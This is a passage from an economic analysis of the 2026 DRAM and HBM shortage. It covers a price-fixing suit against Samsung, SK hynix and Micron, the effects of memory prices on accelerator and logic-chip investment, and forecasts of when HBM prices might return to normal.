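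The investment figures for this period support the makers. SK hynix nearly tripled its capital spending between 2016 and 2018, which a company trying to keep memory scarce would be unlikely to do, even if part of the money went to NAND.

On 25 June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses filed a new suit against Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. They allege that the companies began restricting conventional DRAM in late 2022, moved capacity to HBM, and stopped making older types while prices rose sharply. In the complaint, quoted in MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026), they call the cuts "contrary to all economic and business logic". LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs put the price increase at 697% over 18 months, but TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Face U.S.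 Class-Action Lawsuit Over Alleged DRAM Supply* (2026) gives about 700% over four years.

In September, the makers asked the court to dismiss the suit as a "repackaged version" of the earlier suit that failed, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*. They argued that booming AI demand explained their behaviour, that they had left the DDR4 market at different times, and that they feared Chinese competition in it.

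Judge Noël Wise refused on 14 November. At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling means only that an agreement is plausible. LitNews reports that she treated the claims very differently:

| Claim | The judge's view |
|---|---|
| All three moved capacity to HBM | Not enough alone, since HBM was more profitable when the move began |
| They locked in HBM supply for years, while Samsung and SK hynix refused similar contracts for conventional DRAM | Suggests an agreement |
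| Micron closed its consumer brand, Crucial, at record prices | Suggests an agreement |
| Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new factories | Suggests an agreement |
| All three decided to leave DDR4 in the same quarter of 2025 | Suggests an agreement |
| All three began asking customers nearly identical questions in January 2026 | Strongly suggests an agreement |
| They made similar statements to investors | Doesn't distinguish the case from the one that failed |

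Several of these claims have ordinary explanations. Closing Crucial changed who received Micron's chips but not necessarily how many it made, and data-centre customers were eager to buy them. Asking who will use the memory helps a maker spot double orders, so each company had its own reason to ask. It is harder to explain why all three would choose nearly the same questions in the same month.

The claim that makers refused to expand looks weaker now than it would have a year ago. SEMI expects sales of DRAM equipment to double between 2025 and 2028, and SK hynix's commitments to future capital spending rose ninefold in six months. Makers may still have restrained supply earlier. Factories they delayed in 2023 or 2024 would have been producing memory during this year's shortage, but companies with heavy losses had good reason to delay them even without an agreement to limit supply.

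An agreement among the makers could have made the present shortage deeper or longer, but it wouldn't explain why their margins collapsed in 2019 and 2023. Construction delays and unpredictable demand explain both the booms and the slumps. The makers must answer the complaint by 7 December, and the first case management conference is on 12 January 2027. If the case continues, the plaintiffs, who don't yet have direct evidence of an agreement, can seek internal messages and meeting records.

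## How memory prices change investment in logic chips

Expensive memory can change how many logic chips companies make, and how many factories they build to make them, in five ways.

| Channel | Effect on logic chips | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Memory takes more of a fixed budget | Fewer accelerators | At once, if budgets can't grow |
| Too little HBM to finish accelerators | Fewer accelerators | During a shortage, however large budgets are |
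| More expensive phones and PCs sell less | Fewer phone and PC chips, more foundry capacity for accelerators | Within a few quarters |
| Memory makers compete for machines and builders | Logic factories take longer to build | One to three years later |
| Memory becomes cheap again | More accelerators for the same money | After the shortage |

If cloud providers spend less on logic chips for a year, foundries such as TSMC may not cut their own investment, because they plan factories several years ahead.

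### When the budget is fixed

Suppose a cloud provider has $10 billion to spend on AI systems that cost $40,000 each, including $12,000 of memory. It can buy 250,000 systems. If the price of memory doubles, each system costs $52,000 and the provider can buy only about 192,000. Its spending on everything except memory falls from $7.0 billion to $5.4 billion, even though logic chips cost the same as before.

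The effect depends on memory's share of the cost. The table shows how the number of systems that a fixed budget buys would change.

| Memory's share of cost | Memory price doubles | Memory price halves |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | −13% | +8% |
| 30% | −23% | +18% |
| 47% | −32% | +31% |
| 68% | −40% | +52% |

These figures assume the seller raises its price only by the extra cost of the memory. If it also adds a margin, customers get even fewer systems, but the designer of the logic chip keeps more of the money. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* links the planned increase to memory costs. After a 15% price increase, customers with fixed budgets would buy 13% fewer servers. Nvidia's revenue would stay the same, but TSMC would sell fewer wafers for those servers.

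### TrendForce's forecast for 2027

In August 2026 TrendForce forecast that the big cloud providers' capital expenditure would rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It expected DRAM and NAND flash to take 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If total spending in 2025 was 100, the forecast implies:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

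Spending on everything except memory would fall by 9%, even though budgets grow by 50%. This spending includes buildings, power supply and networking as well as logic chips.

The result is sensitive to memory's share in 2027. If that share were 60% instead of 68%, other spending would rise by 13%. Other spending would fall only if the share exceeded about 65%. The result also depends on memory's share in 2026. Digital Today reports that SemiAnalysis puts it at about 30% of the largest cloud providers' capital expenditure, up from about 8% in 2023 and 2024. Starting from 30%, other spending would fall only if memory's share exceeded 53% in 2027. If memory's share rose to 40%, the share SemiAnalysis expects for Nvidia's systems, other spending would grow by 29%.

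### Nvidia's and TSMC's plans don't fit the forecast

On 1 December Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, repeated the company's forecast of about 75% revenue growth in fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). That would raise revenue from about $424 billion to $740 billion.

Part of that revenue pays for memory. The assumption most favorable to TrendForce's forecast is that memory accounts for all of Nvidia's production costs. Even then, the revenue left after those costs, Nvidia's gross profit, would grow by 71%, from about $313 billion to $537 billion.

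An earlier TrendForce forecast, published by its price service DRAMeXchange, put the 2026 capital expenditure of eight American and Chinese cloud companies at more than $710 billion, 61% above 2025, which implies they spent about $441 billion in 2025. If the August growth rates apply to the same eight companies, their spending on everything except memory would fall from $463 billion in 2026 to $419 billion in 2027.

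The largest cloud providers account for about 56% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If they also provide 56% of its gross profit, they would pay Nvidia $175 billion of the $463 billion and $300 billion of the $419 billion. The money left for buildings, power, networking and other companies' chips would fall by 59%, from $288 billion to $119 billion. Such a drop is hard to believe because they are building data centres as fast as they can. Leasing could explain some of the difference, because it lets a cloud provider use Nvidia's chips without recording their full cost as capital expenditure.

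TSMC is also planning for growth. It expects revenue to grow by 44% in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The headline of 吳's *台積電法說會今登場！2027年營收拚增4成、CoWoS擴產受矚* (2026) points to growth of about 40% in 2027. 박 reports that TSMC's capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. The company now has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to 张's *台积电法说会：Q4营收指引超预期6%* (2026), and analysts expect its capital expenditure to rise by at least a fifth in 2027. TSMC's building plans are weaker evidence than Nvidia's sales forecast, since most of those factories will serve demand in 2028 and later.

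### Why TrendForce's memory share may be too high

TrendForce cites higher HBM prices as a reason for memory's growing share, so its forecast clearly includes the HBM inside accelerators. But TrendForce doesn't say whether it values that HBM at the memory maker's price or at what the cloud provider pays. In the earlier invented example, the memory maker charges $3,000 for HBM, which is 8% of the $36,000 that the cloud provider pays. Adding Nvidia's 75% margin raises the HBM's value to $12,000, a third of the total, but this counts part of Nvidia's profit as spending on memory.

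The price assumption matters even more. TrendForce's figures imply that cloud providers' spending on memory will more than double in 2027, from 93 to 202. TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by only 27%. If cloud providers' purchases grow at the same rate, the average price they pay has to rise by 71%.

Part of that increase would happen even if contract prices for conventional DRAM stayed flat in 2027. After rising throughout 2026, they should end the year about 28% above their 2026 average, so holding at that level would make the 2027 average about 28% higher. HBM will add to this because its price is due to more than double. If HBM makes up 15% of what cloud providers spend on memory, the average increase in memory prices would be about 42%.

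| Average memory price in 2027 | Memory spending | Everything else | Change in everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| +28% (prices stay at their end-2026 level) | 151 | 146 | +39% |
| +42% (the same, but HBM more than doubles) | 168 | 129 | +23% |
| +63% | 193 | 104 | about 0% |
| +71% (implied by TrendForce) | 202 | 95 | −9% |

Other spending will fall only if conventional DRAM becomes much more expensive in 2027 than it is now. That could happen, but price ceilings in long-term agreements will make it less likely. TrendForce expects prices to remain "broadly elevated", which doesn't suggest another steep rise.

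A 68% share is also hard to reconcile with a forecast that the research firm Gartner published a day before TrendForce's. Gartner (2026) expects worldwide memory revenue of $837 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. If TrendForce's percentages apply to the eight cloud companies, they would spend $410 billion on memory this year, about half the world total, and $891 billion next year. SK hynix expects the whole DRAM market to grow by about 25% in 2027, almost as fast as the supply of server DRAM and HBM, so the cloud companies' share of the memory produced would hardly change. If they still accounted for half of memory revenue, the world total would have to be about $1.8 trillion.

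Gartner's figure may be too low, since DRAM sales alone reached an annual rate of $770 billion in the third quarter. But its forecast implies that sales of all other chips will grow from about $716 billion in 2026. If total chip sales reach $1.9 trillion in 2027, memory sales would have to exceed almost $1.2 trillion for sales of other chips to fall.

### Cloud budgets have stretched

Cloud providers have so far responded to higher prices by spending more, which the fixed-budget calculation also assumes they don't do. TrendForce's forecast for growth in their 2026 spending rose from 61% to 98%, although the two forecasts may not cover exactly the same companies. If 2025 spending is set at 100, the forecast for 2026 rose by 37, which is 40% of the 93 that TrendForce expects them to spend on memory that year. The four largest American cloud providers now plan to spend about $730 billion in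 2026, up from the $645 billion they planned in January.

Providers may have raised their budgets because of memory prices, but demand for AI services also grew faster than expected, and those that wanted more computing would have spent more anyway. Either way, expensive memory didn't force them to cut their purchases of accelerators.

Budgets may also grow faster in 2027 than TrendForce expects. On its October investor call, SK hynix cited a market forecast that cloud providers' capital expenditure would grow by more than 60%, according to 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. If memory took 68% of the total, budgets would have to grow by 66% for other spending to stay flat.

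### Too little HBM to finish accelerators

Cloud providers can't buy more accelerators than Nvidia can finish, however much money they have. In August Huang said that Nvidia's growth forecast for fiscal 2028, then 70%, reflected the limited supply of memory. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says it would be making a whole lot more money* quotes him as saying that "the unconstrained would be a lot higher". Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Kress, customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling, presumably of revenue. Doubling this year's expected revenue would give about $848 billion, $108 billion more than Nvidia now forecasts. Memory may not explain the whole difference, since Nvidia described its entire supply chain as constrained.

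SK hynix said in October that customers wanted more than twice as much as it could supply. Some of those requests may be double orders, though the company thinks the demand it is negotiating will very likely turn into sales.

Nvidia's growth forecast is close to what the supply of HBM allows. If Nvidia's prices rise by 15%, it must sell about 52% more systems to increase revenue by 75%. TrendForce expects HBM shipments to grow by 50–60% in 2027. The match is partly a coincidence, because Nvidia could change its share of the HBM supply or the amount of HBM it puts in each accelerator.

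High prices for conventional DRAM make the HBM shortage worse because they give memory makers less reason to convert more of their factories to HBM. A rise in the price of ordinary server memory can therefore reduce the number of accelerators built, even if the price of HBM doesn't change.

The shortage of HBM probably has little effect on how much TSMC invests. TSMC can sell its advanced wafers to other customers, and it has to plan for the years after the shortage.

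### How designers save memory

Designers can get more accelerators from the same supply of HBM by putting less in each one. Nvidia originally planned up to one terabyte for each Rubin Ultra. 권 reports that Nvidia has tested at least three versions with different amounts, including samples with 192 and 256 gigabytes. Both are a quarter or less of the original maximum and below the 288 gigabytes in the current Rubin chip.

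The samples' memory capacities are consistent with the move from stacks of 12 memory chips to stacks of eight. Eight of the eight-chip stacks hold 192 gigabytes with three-gigabyte chips and 256 gigabytes with four-gigabyte chips. Nvidia hasn't settled the final design. It was also worried that 12-chip stacks of the next generation, HBM4E, might not pass its tests in time.

The change has also begun to affect current products. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia asked Samsung and SK hynix for a larger share of eight-chip memory stacks for Vera Rubin. Heat and packaging yields were also reasons, so Nvidia might have wanted some shorter stacks even without a shortage.

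Shorter stacks waste fewer chips. Suppose a maker has 960 good memory chips and each layer succeeds 98% of the time, as before. It can build 80 stacks of 12, of which about 63 will work, or 120 stacks of eight, of which about 102 will work. With stacks of eight, the customer gets 63% more working stacks and 8% more usable memory in total.

SK hynix told investors that customers were choosing shorter stacks to build more accelerators from a limited supply. It said its profits wouldn't suffer, partly because larger HBM4E chips would replace much of the lost capacity. If each chip holds four gigabytes instead of three, going from 12 chips to eight reduces a stack's capacity by 11% rather than 33%. Dividing the same memory chips among shorter stacks also takes more base dies, the logic chips that TSMC makes for SK hynix's HBM4. In the example, the number of base dies rises from 80 to 120, so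 saving memory slightly increases demand for logic wafers.

Nvidia has also lowered its memory speed requirements. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) reports that Rubin's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, fell from 22 to 19.2 terabytes a second. Each line between an HBM4 stack and the processor now has to carry about 9.4 gigabits a second instead of 10.7. More of memory makers' stacks should meet the lower target.

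The shortage may not be the only reason for that change. *Für Vera Rubin* (Schilling, 2026) confirms that Nvidia also reduced the speed of the links between GPUs by 17%, and the speed of those links does not depend on the supply of HBM.

Customers can need more logic chips when each chip has slower or smaller memory. If memory speed limits how fast a model runs, a provider needs 15% more of the slower Rubin chips to do the same work. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. It would fit on one accelerator with a terabyte of memory but would need three with 192 gigabytes each. Li (2026) also suggests in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that cloud providers may have to reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models.

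Software can reduce the need for memory as well. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight halves the space a model takes up, usually with a small loss of accuracy. Many services also keep intermediate results so that a model doesn't have to reprocess a long conversation before each answer. They can move the results they need less often from HBM to NAND flash, and SK hynix is developing faster drives for this purpose. This saves HBM but increases demand for flash, which is also scarce.

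Cheaper kinds of memory run into the same problem. GDDR, the memory used in graphics cards, costs less to make than HBM because makers don't stack it. 蘇 reports that AI chips are now the main source of growth in demand for GDDR7, the newest version, but memory makers are using much of the factory capacity that GDDR7 needs to make server DRAM instead. TrendForce mentions the more radical option of permanently building a model's parameters into a logic chip. Such a chip would need far less memory and much more logic, but its owner would have to replace it to change the model.

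### Fewer phones and PCs

In the year to the third quarter, the cost of the eight gigabytes of memory in a cheap phone rose by $95, from about $27 to $122 at average DRAM prices. The maker of a phone that sold for $300 can't absorb that increase, and many buyers won't pay it. An expensive phone with 12 gigabytes costs $142 more to make, but the increase is less noticeable in a price of $1,000.

Shipments of phones and PCs have fallen by about 20%. 蘇 reports that phone production was still shrinking in the fourth quarter, and SK hynix expects sales of both to fall further. Even the basic DRAM chip in ordinary laptops reached a record price in October, for the 19th month in a row (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). PC makers are still buying memory because they expect less to be available in 2027.

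When fewer phones and PCs are built, fewer processors are needed, which frees foundry capacity for other chips. Phones brought in about $9.8 billion of TSMC's third-quarter revenue. If phone makers ordered 20% fewer chips, TSMC could offer other customers about $2 billion of production a quarter. TSMC expects its revenue to grow by $6.6 billion in the fourth quarter, so the freed capacity could supply at most 30% of that quarter's growth.

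The real amount is probably smaller. High memory prices reduce sales of cheap phones most, and many of those phones' processors come from older production lines that can't make accelerators. Lower sales of expensive phones free up more useful capacity. Accelerators have taken up only a small part of leading-edge capacity, so even a few percent of it could make many more. But those extra accelerators would also need HBM.

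Making fewer PC processors can free capacity for server processors, since the two often use similar production lines. 蘇 reports that the supply of server processors had improved by the fourth quarter, but does not say why. Cloud providers responded by ordering more DRAM for the additional servers, and these orders helped keep memory prices high.

The effect is bad for companies that depend on phones and PCs, such as Arm. Designers of phone processors have no accelerator business large enough to offset the loss.

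### Competition for machines and builders

Memory makers are investing their record profits in new factories, which need many of the same scarce machines and skilled workers as logic factories. SK hynix plans to increase capital spending substantially in 2027, when it will also start production at its first factory in Yongin, South Korea.

In SEMI's forecast, DRAM makers' share of spending on wafer fabrication equipment rises from 24% in 2025 to 28% in 2027. The share of foundries and other logic makers falls from 56% to 53%, but their spending rises by 40%, to $92 billion. At their 2025 share, they would spend about $98 billion in 2027. The $6 billion difference is a rough upper limit on what they lose to DRAM makers, because it assumes that equipment makers would have sold just as much without the memory boom.

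A shortage of one type of machine can still delay a logic factory by more than you would expect from that average. ASML's most advanced lithography machines are the clearest example, because both DRAM and logic makers are buying more of them. Competition for builders is more local. SK hynix builds mainly in South Korea and TSMC mainly in Taiwan, so they seldom need the same workers. Memory and logic makers are more likely to compete for specialist engineers and contractors in the United States, where TSMC, Samsung and Micron are all building.

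This channel works slowly. Sending a machine to a DRAM factory instead of a logic factory in 2026 won't reduce logic chip output until 2027 or 2028. By then the machine will also be producing memory needed to finish accelerators.

### When memory becomes cheap again

If memory prices fell, cloud providers could use the savings to buy more systems, but only if foundries could make the extra logic chips. Otherwise the price of logic chips would rise and logic chipmakers would receive much of the savings, as in the earlier two-input example.

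If memory prices fell, cloud providers wouldn't get the whole benefit at once. SK hynix's long-term agreements usually last five years, so a customer may keep paying more than the market price. HBM prices for 2027 are mostly fixed already, so a fall that year would lower the cost of server memory before that of accelerators.

The effect on logic makers also depends on why memory becomes cheap. They gain if new factories end the shortage. But if cloud providers cut their AI spending, orders for logic chips fall along with memory prices, and cheaper memory would only partly offset the lost orders.

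The 2019 slump in memory prices is weak evidence of how cheaper memory affects investment in logic chips. Cloud providers had paused their purchases in late 2018, although *Memory is now 50% of AI spending* (Mark, 2026) reports that DRAM prices fell by 47% in 2019 without any drop in demand. TSMC raised its capital expenditure from about $10 billion to $15 billion that year, but mainly to prepare for 5G phones.

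Memory makers don't expect prices to fall soon. *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit* (Morales, 2026) reports that Micron can't yet predict when supply will catch up with demand. Micron profits when its customers believe this. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the opposite risk, that the industry will eventually build too much.

### What held back accelerators in 2026

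A lack of money and a lack of HBM both reduce the number of accelerators, but they should leave different traces.

| | If budgets were the limit | If HBM were the limit | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accelerators | Unsold stock or discounts | Sold out | Sold out |
| Cloud spending plans | Little change as memory prices rise | Free to rise | Raised by 13% since January |
| Rents for older accelerators | Steady or falling | Rising | Rising |
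| Memory in each new accelerator | Less | Less | Less |

The first three rows suggest that the memory market held back accelerators in 2026 mainly through HBM supply rather than through cloud providers' budgets. They don't rule out shortages of advanced wafers or other parts, which would look much the same. The HBM shortage limited growth but didn't stop it, and neither Nvidia nor TSMC has reduced its plans because of memory prices.

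In 2027, budgets could limit purchases of AI systems more than HBM supply does. If the four largest American cloud providers increased their spending by 50%, they would need another $365 billion. Their free cash flow is far too small to cover that, so most of the money would have to come from borrowing or from faster growth in cash from customers. If they couldn't raise it and kept their budgets at the 2026 level, a 28% increase in the average memory price would reduce the number of systems they could buy by 8–12%. Unsold accelerators and falling rents would then be early signs that budgets had become the tighter limit.

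More HBM could also make logic chips the limit on accelerator production. If designers cut the memory in each accelerator by a third while HBM shipments grew by 50%, there would be enough HBM for 125% more accelerators. TSMC would struggle to make that many logic chips in a year, and cloud providers would struggle to find enough electricity to run the accelerators. Logic makers would then have more reason to invest and could raise prices more easily, even if memory remained expensive.

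## When high-bandwidth memory prices could return to normal

Some forecasters expect memory prices to stabilise in 2027, while SK hynix expects a shortage until 2030. Both could be right because they describe different events. Prices first stop rising, then fall, and are back to normal only when makers' returns have dropped to their cost of capital. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) prices should normalise later than conventional DRAM prices because makers usually fix HBM prices for a year at a time.

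### Slower increases, lower prices and normal returns

TrendForce forecast on 18 November that conventional DRAM prices would rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two, EconoTimes reports. Although the increases shrink, they would compound to 8–31% over the year.

TrendForce became more cautious nine days later. *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), a report from the Japanese technology site すまほん!!, describes two scenarios. In the base case, prices level off in the second half of 2027 and start to fall in the first quarter of 2028. In the pessimistic case, they start to fall in the last quarter of 2027. If the forecasts for early 2027 still hold, the base case implies that prices would rise 8% to 19% in 2027. Combined with the 10% to 15% rise expected this quarter, conventional DRAM would peak at 19% to 37% above its third-quarter price.

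Normal returns are much further away. Prices would have to fall by about 74% to eliminate SK hynix's economic profit. The true figure is probably higher, because the company agreed in 2025 to pay staff a tenth of its operating profit as bonuses, which would shrink as profits fell. Allowing for that, prices would have to fall by about 82%.

If these percentages apply to all DRAM, the average price would have to fall from $1.90 per gigabit to between 35 and 50 cents before SK hynix stopped earning an economic profit. The average a year earlier was 42 cents. Prices fell by 66% and 68% in the last two slumps. A similar fall from the 2027 peak would still leave SK hynix with an economic profit, unless its new factories raised its costs a lot.

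We can work out a normal HBM price from the same range for conventional DRAM, 35 to 50 cents per gigabit. If the trade ratio is three and HBM's extra packaging costs 30 cents per gigabit, a maker would earn as much from HBM at $1.35 to $1.80 as from conventional DRAM. HBM sold for about $1.70 on average in 2026, so its price is roughly normal by this measure. TrendForce expects an average of $3.70 in 2027, and the price would then have to fall by 51% to 64% to return to normal. A trade ratio of four would raise the normal price to between $1.70 and $2.30.

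### The new factories

| Factory | First output | Full output (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | Already producing | End of 2026 |
| SK hynix Yongin, first building, phase 1 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Early 2029 |
| SK hynix Yongin, first building, phase 2 | 2029 (estimate) | 2030 |
| SK hynix Yongin Y2 and Cheongju M17 | 2029–30 (estimate) | After 2030 |
| Samsung P4, remaining lines | 2026–27 (estimate) | 2028 |
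| Samsung P5 | 2028 | 2029–30 |
| Micron Tongluo, Taiwan | Second half of 2027 | 2028–29 |
| Micron Idaho, first factory | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| Micron Idaho, second factory | Around the end of 2028 | 2030 |
| Micron New York | 2030 | After 2030 |
| CXMT, China | Already producing, expanding | Unknown |

Most of the full-output dates are based on an assumed 12 to 18 months from the first wafers. SK hynix set the M15X date itself, according to *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026). The Samsung P5 date is a target from November 2025, and the dates for Tongluo and the second Idaho factory are also company plans from last winter, so all three may have changed.

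Yongin is the best-documented new factory. *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026) reports that phase 1 was 86% complete in early November. SK hynix plans to open the first clean room in February 2027 and produce the first wafers for sale in the fourth quarter. The building for phase 2 is due in June 2028. The first set of machines will process only about 20,000 wafers a month, according to *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* (Wang, 2026).

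SK hynix has also approved 35.2 trillion won for a second Yongin factory and 19.1 trillion won for M17 (권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자*). It has brought its long-term Yongin schedule forward by 12 years but says even that won't meet demand (Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

A maker can finish a building without committing to fill it with machines. SK hynix is putting up its buildings early but will open the clean rooms in stages, as 정 and 황 (2026) report in *SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"*. The company can stop before buying most of the machines if demand weakens, or expand more quickly if demand holds up. Delivery times for the machines have lengthened to between one and two years, according to C.J. Muse, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor, quoted in MarketWatch's *SK Hynix delivered on third-quarter results* (2026).

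Micron's American factories will add little to supply before 2028. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: After the DC Summit, 'RAMageddon' Takes Center Stage*, gives a date of mid-2027 for the first Idaho factory and 2030 for New York. SK hynix's plant in Indiana, due to reach mass production in 2029, will package HBM but won't make DRAM wafers.

### From wafers to bits

The world's DRAM makers process roughly two million wafers a month. Samsung's plans support this estimate. It plans to process 250,000 HBM wafers a month and is forecast to have 40% of HBM shipments, which implies about 625,000 HBM wafers a month across the industry in 2027. If these are 30% of all DRAM wafers, the total is about 2.1 million a month.

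The first 20,000 wafers a month at Yongin would therefore add about 1%. At 25,000 gigabits per wafer, they could hold 500 million gigabits of conventional DRAM. If SK hynix used them all for HBM, they would hold a third as much, which is enough for about 580,000 stacks of 36 gigabytes, or about 72,000 accelerators with eight stacks each.

To compare total supply with demand, we count each bit of HBM as three bits of conventional DRAM. In the table, we set 2026 capacity at 100 and HBM's use of it at 20, which is about the average of HBM's share of wafers at the start and end of the year. For 2027, we use SK hynix's forecast of roughly 25% growth in the DRAM market and the midpoint of TrendForce's forecast for HBM.

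| | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM bits | 80 | 98 | 22.5% |
| HBM bits | 6.7 | 10.3 | 55% |
| All DRAM bits | 86.7 | 108.3 | 25% |
| **Capacity used** | **100** | **129** | **29%** |

Memory makers need 29% more capacity to produce 25% more bits. That may be possible, since SK hynix expects its DRAM shipments to grow by about 25% in the fourth quarter of 2026 alone, according to 董, as its M15X plant and newest process add output.

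From 2028, the new factories might increase wafer output by about 8% a year. SEMI expects DRAM makers to spend $49 billion on equipment in 2027. If half of that goes to new capacity, and equipment costs $150 million per 1,000 wafers a month, as assumed earlier, it would pay for about 165,000 wafers a month. With newer processes providing 15% more bits per wafer, capacity in bits would grow by about 25% a year. That estimate could be too high, because SK hynix argues that newer processes are yielding smaller gains.

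### Three estimates of when supply catches up

The least certain number in the estimate is how much more memory buyers would want at a normal price. SK hynix says customers want more than twice what it can supply, but that figure may include duplicate orders, so past price falls are a useful second guide. If 1% more supply lowers the price by 5%, the price would return to normal once supply grew by about 30%.

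The earlier examples assumed that 1% more supply would lower the price by only 2%. That would put unmet demand at almost 100%, in line with SK hynix's claim. But the 66% price fall of 2018–19 would then have required supply to outgrow demand by about 70% in 13 months, which is hard to believe. With the stronger price response, 24% would have been enough.

The next table therefore starts with unmet demand of 20%, 30% or 40%, measured at a normal price. In every case, capacity grows by 29% in 2027 and 25% a year after that. Demand growth again gives HBM triple weight. In the middle case, 65% more demand for HBM and 15% more for conventional DRAM raise total weighted demand by 25% in 2027.

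| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand growth in 2027 | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Demand growth per year from 2028 | 5% | 15% | 17% |
| Unmet demand in 2026 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Unmet demand in 2027 | 12% | 26% | 41% |
| Unmet demand in 2028 | None | 16% | 32% |
| Unmet demand in 2029 | None | 7% | 24% |
| Unmet demand in 2030 | None | None | 16% |
| **Supply catches up** | **2028** | **2030** | **2033** |

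In the middle case, the price falls by about a third every year from 2028. TrendForce could therefore be right that prices will fall in 2028, even if SK hynix is right that supply will stay short of demand until 2030.

Small changes in demand growth move the date a lot. If demand grew by 10% a year from 2028 instead of 15%, supply would catch up in 2029 in the middle case. With unmet demand of almost 100% at the start, supply wouldn't catch up until about 2035. The slow case probably puts the date too late, because several more years of very high prices would lead makers to add more capacity.

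Prices could also return to normal early and then rebound. In the earlier stockpiling example, a customer running down its stock spent two quarters buying 31% less than it used. If many customers did this in 2028, the drop in purchases would, for half a year, more than close the 16% gap in the middle case. A rapid price fall in 2028 would therefore not prove that the shortage had ended permanently.

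HBM prices should follow conventional DRAM prices with a delay. If talks over 2028 HBM prices take place at the same time of year as this year's talks, conventional DRAM prices will be at or near their peak, so HBM could become even more expensive in 2028 while conventional DRAM gets cheaper.

Allowing for a delay of up to a year, HBM prices would return to normal in about 2029 in the fast case, 2030 or 2031 in the middle case, and 2033 or 2034 in the slow case. The middle case is the most plausible if AI spending keeps growing, though more slowly. A sharp spending cut could bring the date forward to 2028 by forcing makers to renegotiate their contracts.

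### How long-term agreements delay a fall

SK hynix's five-year agreements with 14 customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Under these agreements, prices follow the market within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits. The company wants to keep the same share of capacity under contract in later years and is discussing longer terms with some customers.

SK hynix also describes its DRAM and HBM capacity as "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes volumes still under negotiation.

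The next table assumes that half of a maker's output has a minimum price of 70 and a maximum of 120, on a scale where the current market price is 100. SK hynix hasn't published its actual price limits.

| Market price | Price under agreements | Maker's average price |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 120 | 130 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 70 | 65 |
| 40 | 70 | 55 |
| 25 | 70 | 47.5 |

At a market price of 25, a maker like SK hynix would earn roughly its cost of capital without agreements. With them, its average price would be almost twice as high, and its profits would stay well above normal until the agreements expired. Many of those signed in 2026 would expire in 2031.

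Agreements also make a shortage worse for customers without them. If total supply is 10% short and customers with agreements account for half of demand and receive everything they need, the other customers get 20% less than they want. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expects the imbalance to worsen in 2027 as makers sign more agreements. North American cloud providers also ordered more server memory after negotiating their own agreements. Those orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026).

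The minimum prices may not hold in a slump. Memory makers also signed long-term agreements in earlier shortages, but these typically fixed volumes and left prices open to regular negotiation. When the market weakened, customers could demand lower prices and postpone deliveries without formally breaking the contract.

Customers in other industries have escaped stricter contracts. In 2023 Himax, a Taiwanese designer of display chips, paid to end several expensive agreements with foundries early. The German solar company SolarWorld agreed to buy polysilicon, the raw material for solar cells, before the price of polysilicon collapsed. In 2016 an American court ordered a SolarWorld subsidiary to pay the supplier Hemlock $793 million. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the following year, so the ruling didn't guarantee that Hemlock would be paid.

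A deposit helps keep a customer in a supply agreement only if it is large enough compared with what the customer would save by leaving. Suppose a customer has to buy $10 billion of memory a year for three more years at the minimum price of 70, and the market price drops to 40. It would overpay by about $4.3 billion a year, or $12.9 billion in total, so a $2 billion deposit alone wouldn't keep it in the agreement. It might stay anyway because it needs the same supplier for its next generation of accelerators, but it could use future orders to bargain for a lower price now.

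Today's customers include some of the richest companies in the world, so they are less likely to become insolvent than SolarWorld was. They are more likely to renegotiate. Memory makers would probably accept somewhat lower prices in return for longer contracts, which would spread the fall in profits over more years.

### Who expects what

| Forecaster | Expectation | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Shortage through 2030 | Sells memory and wants customers to sign long agreements |
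| Counterpoint | Prices stabilise around mid-2027 | Sells market research |
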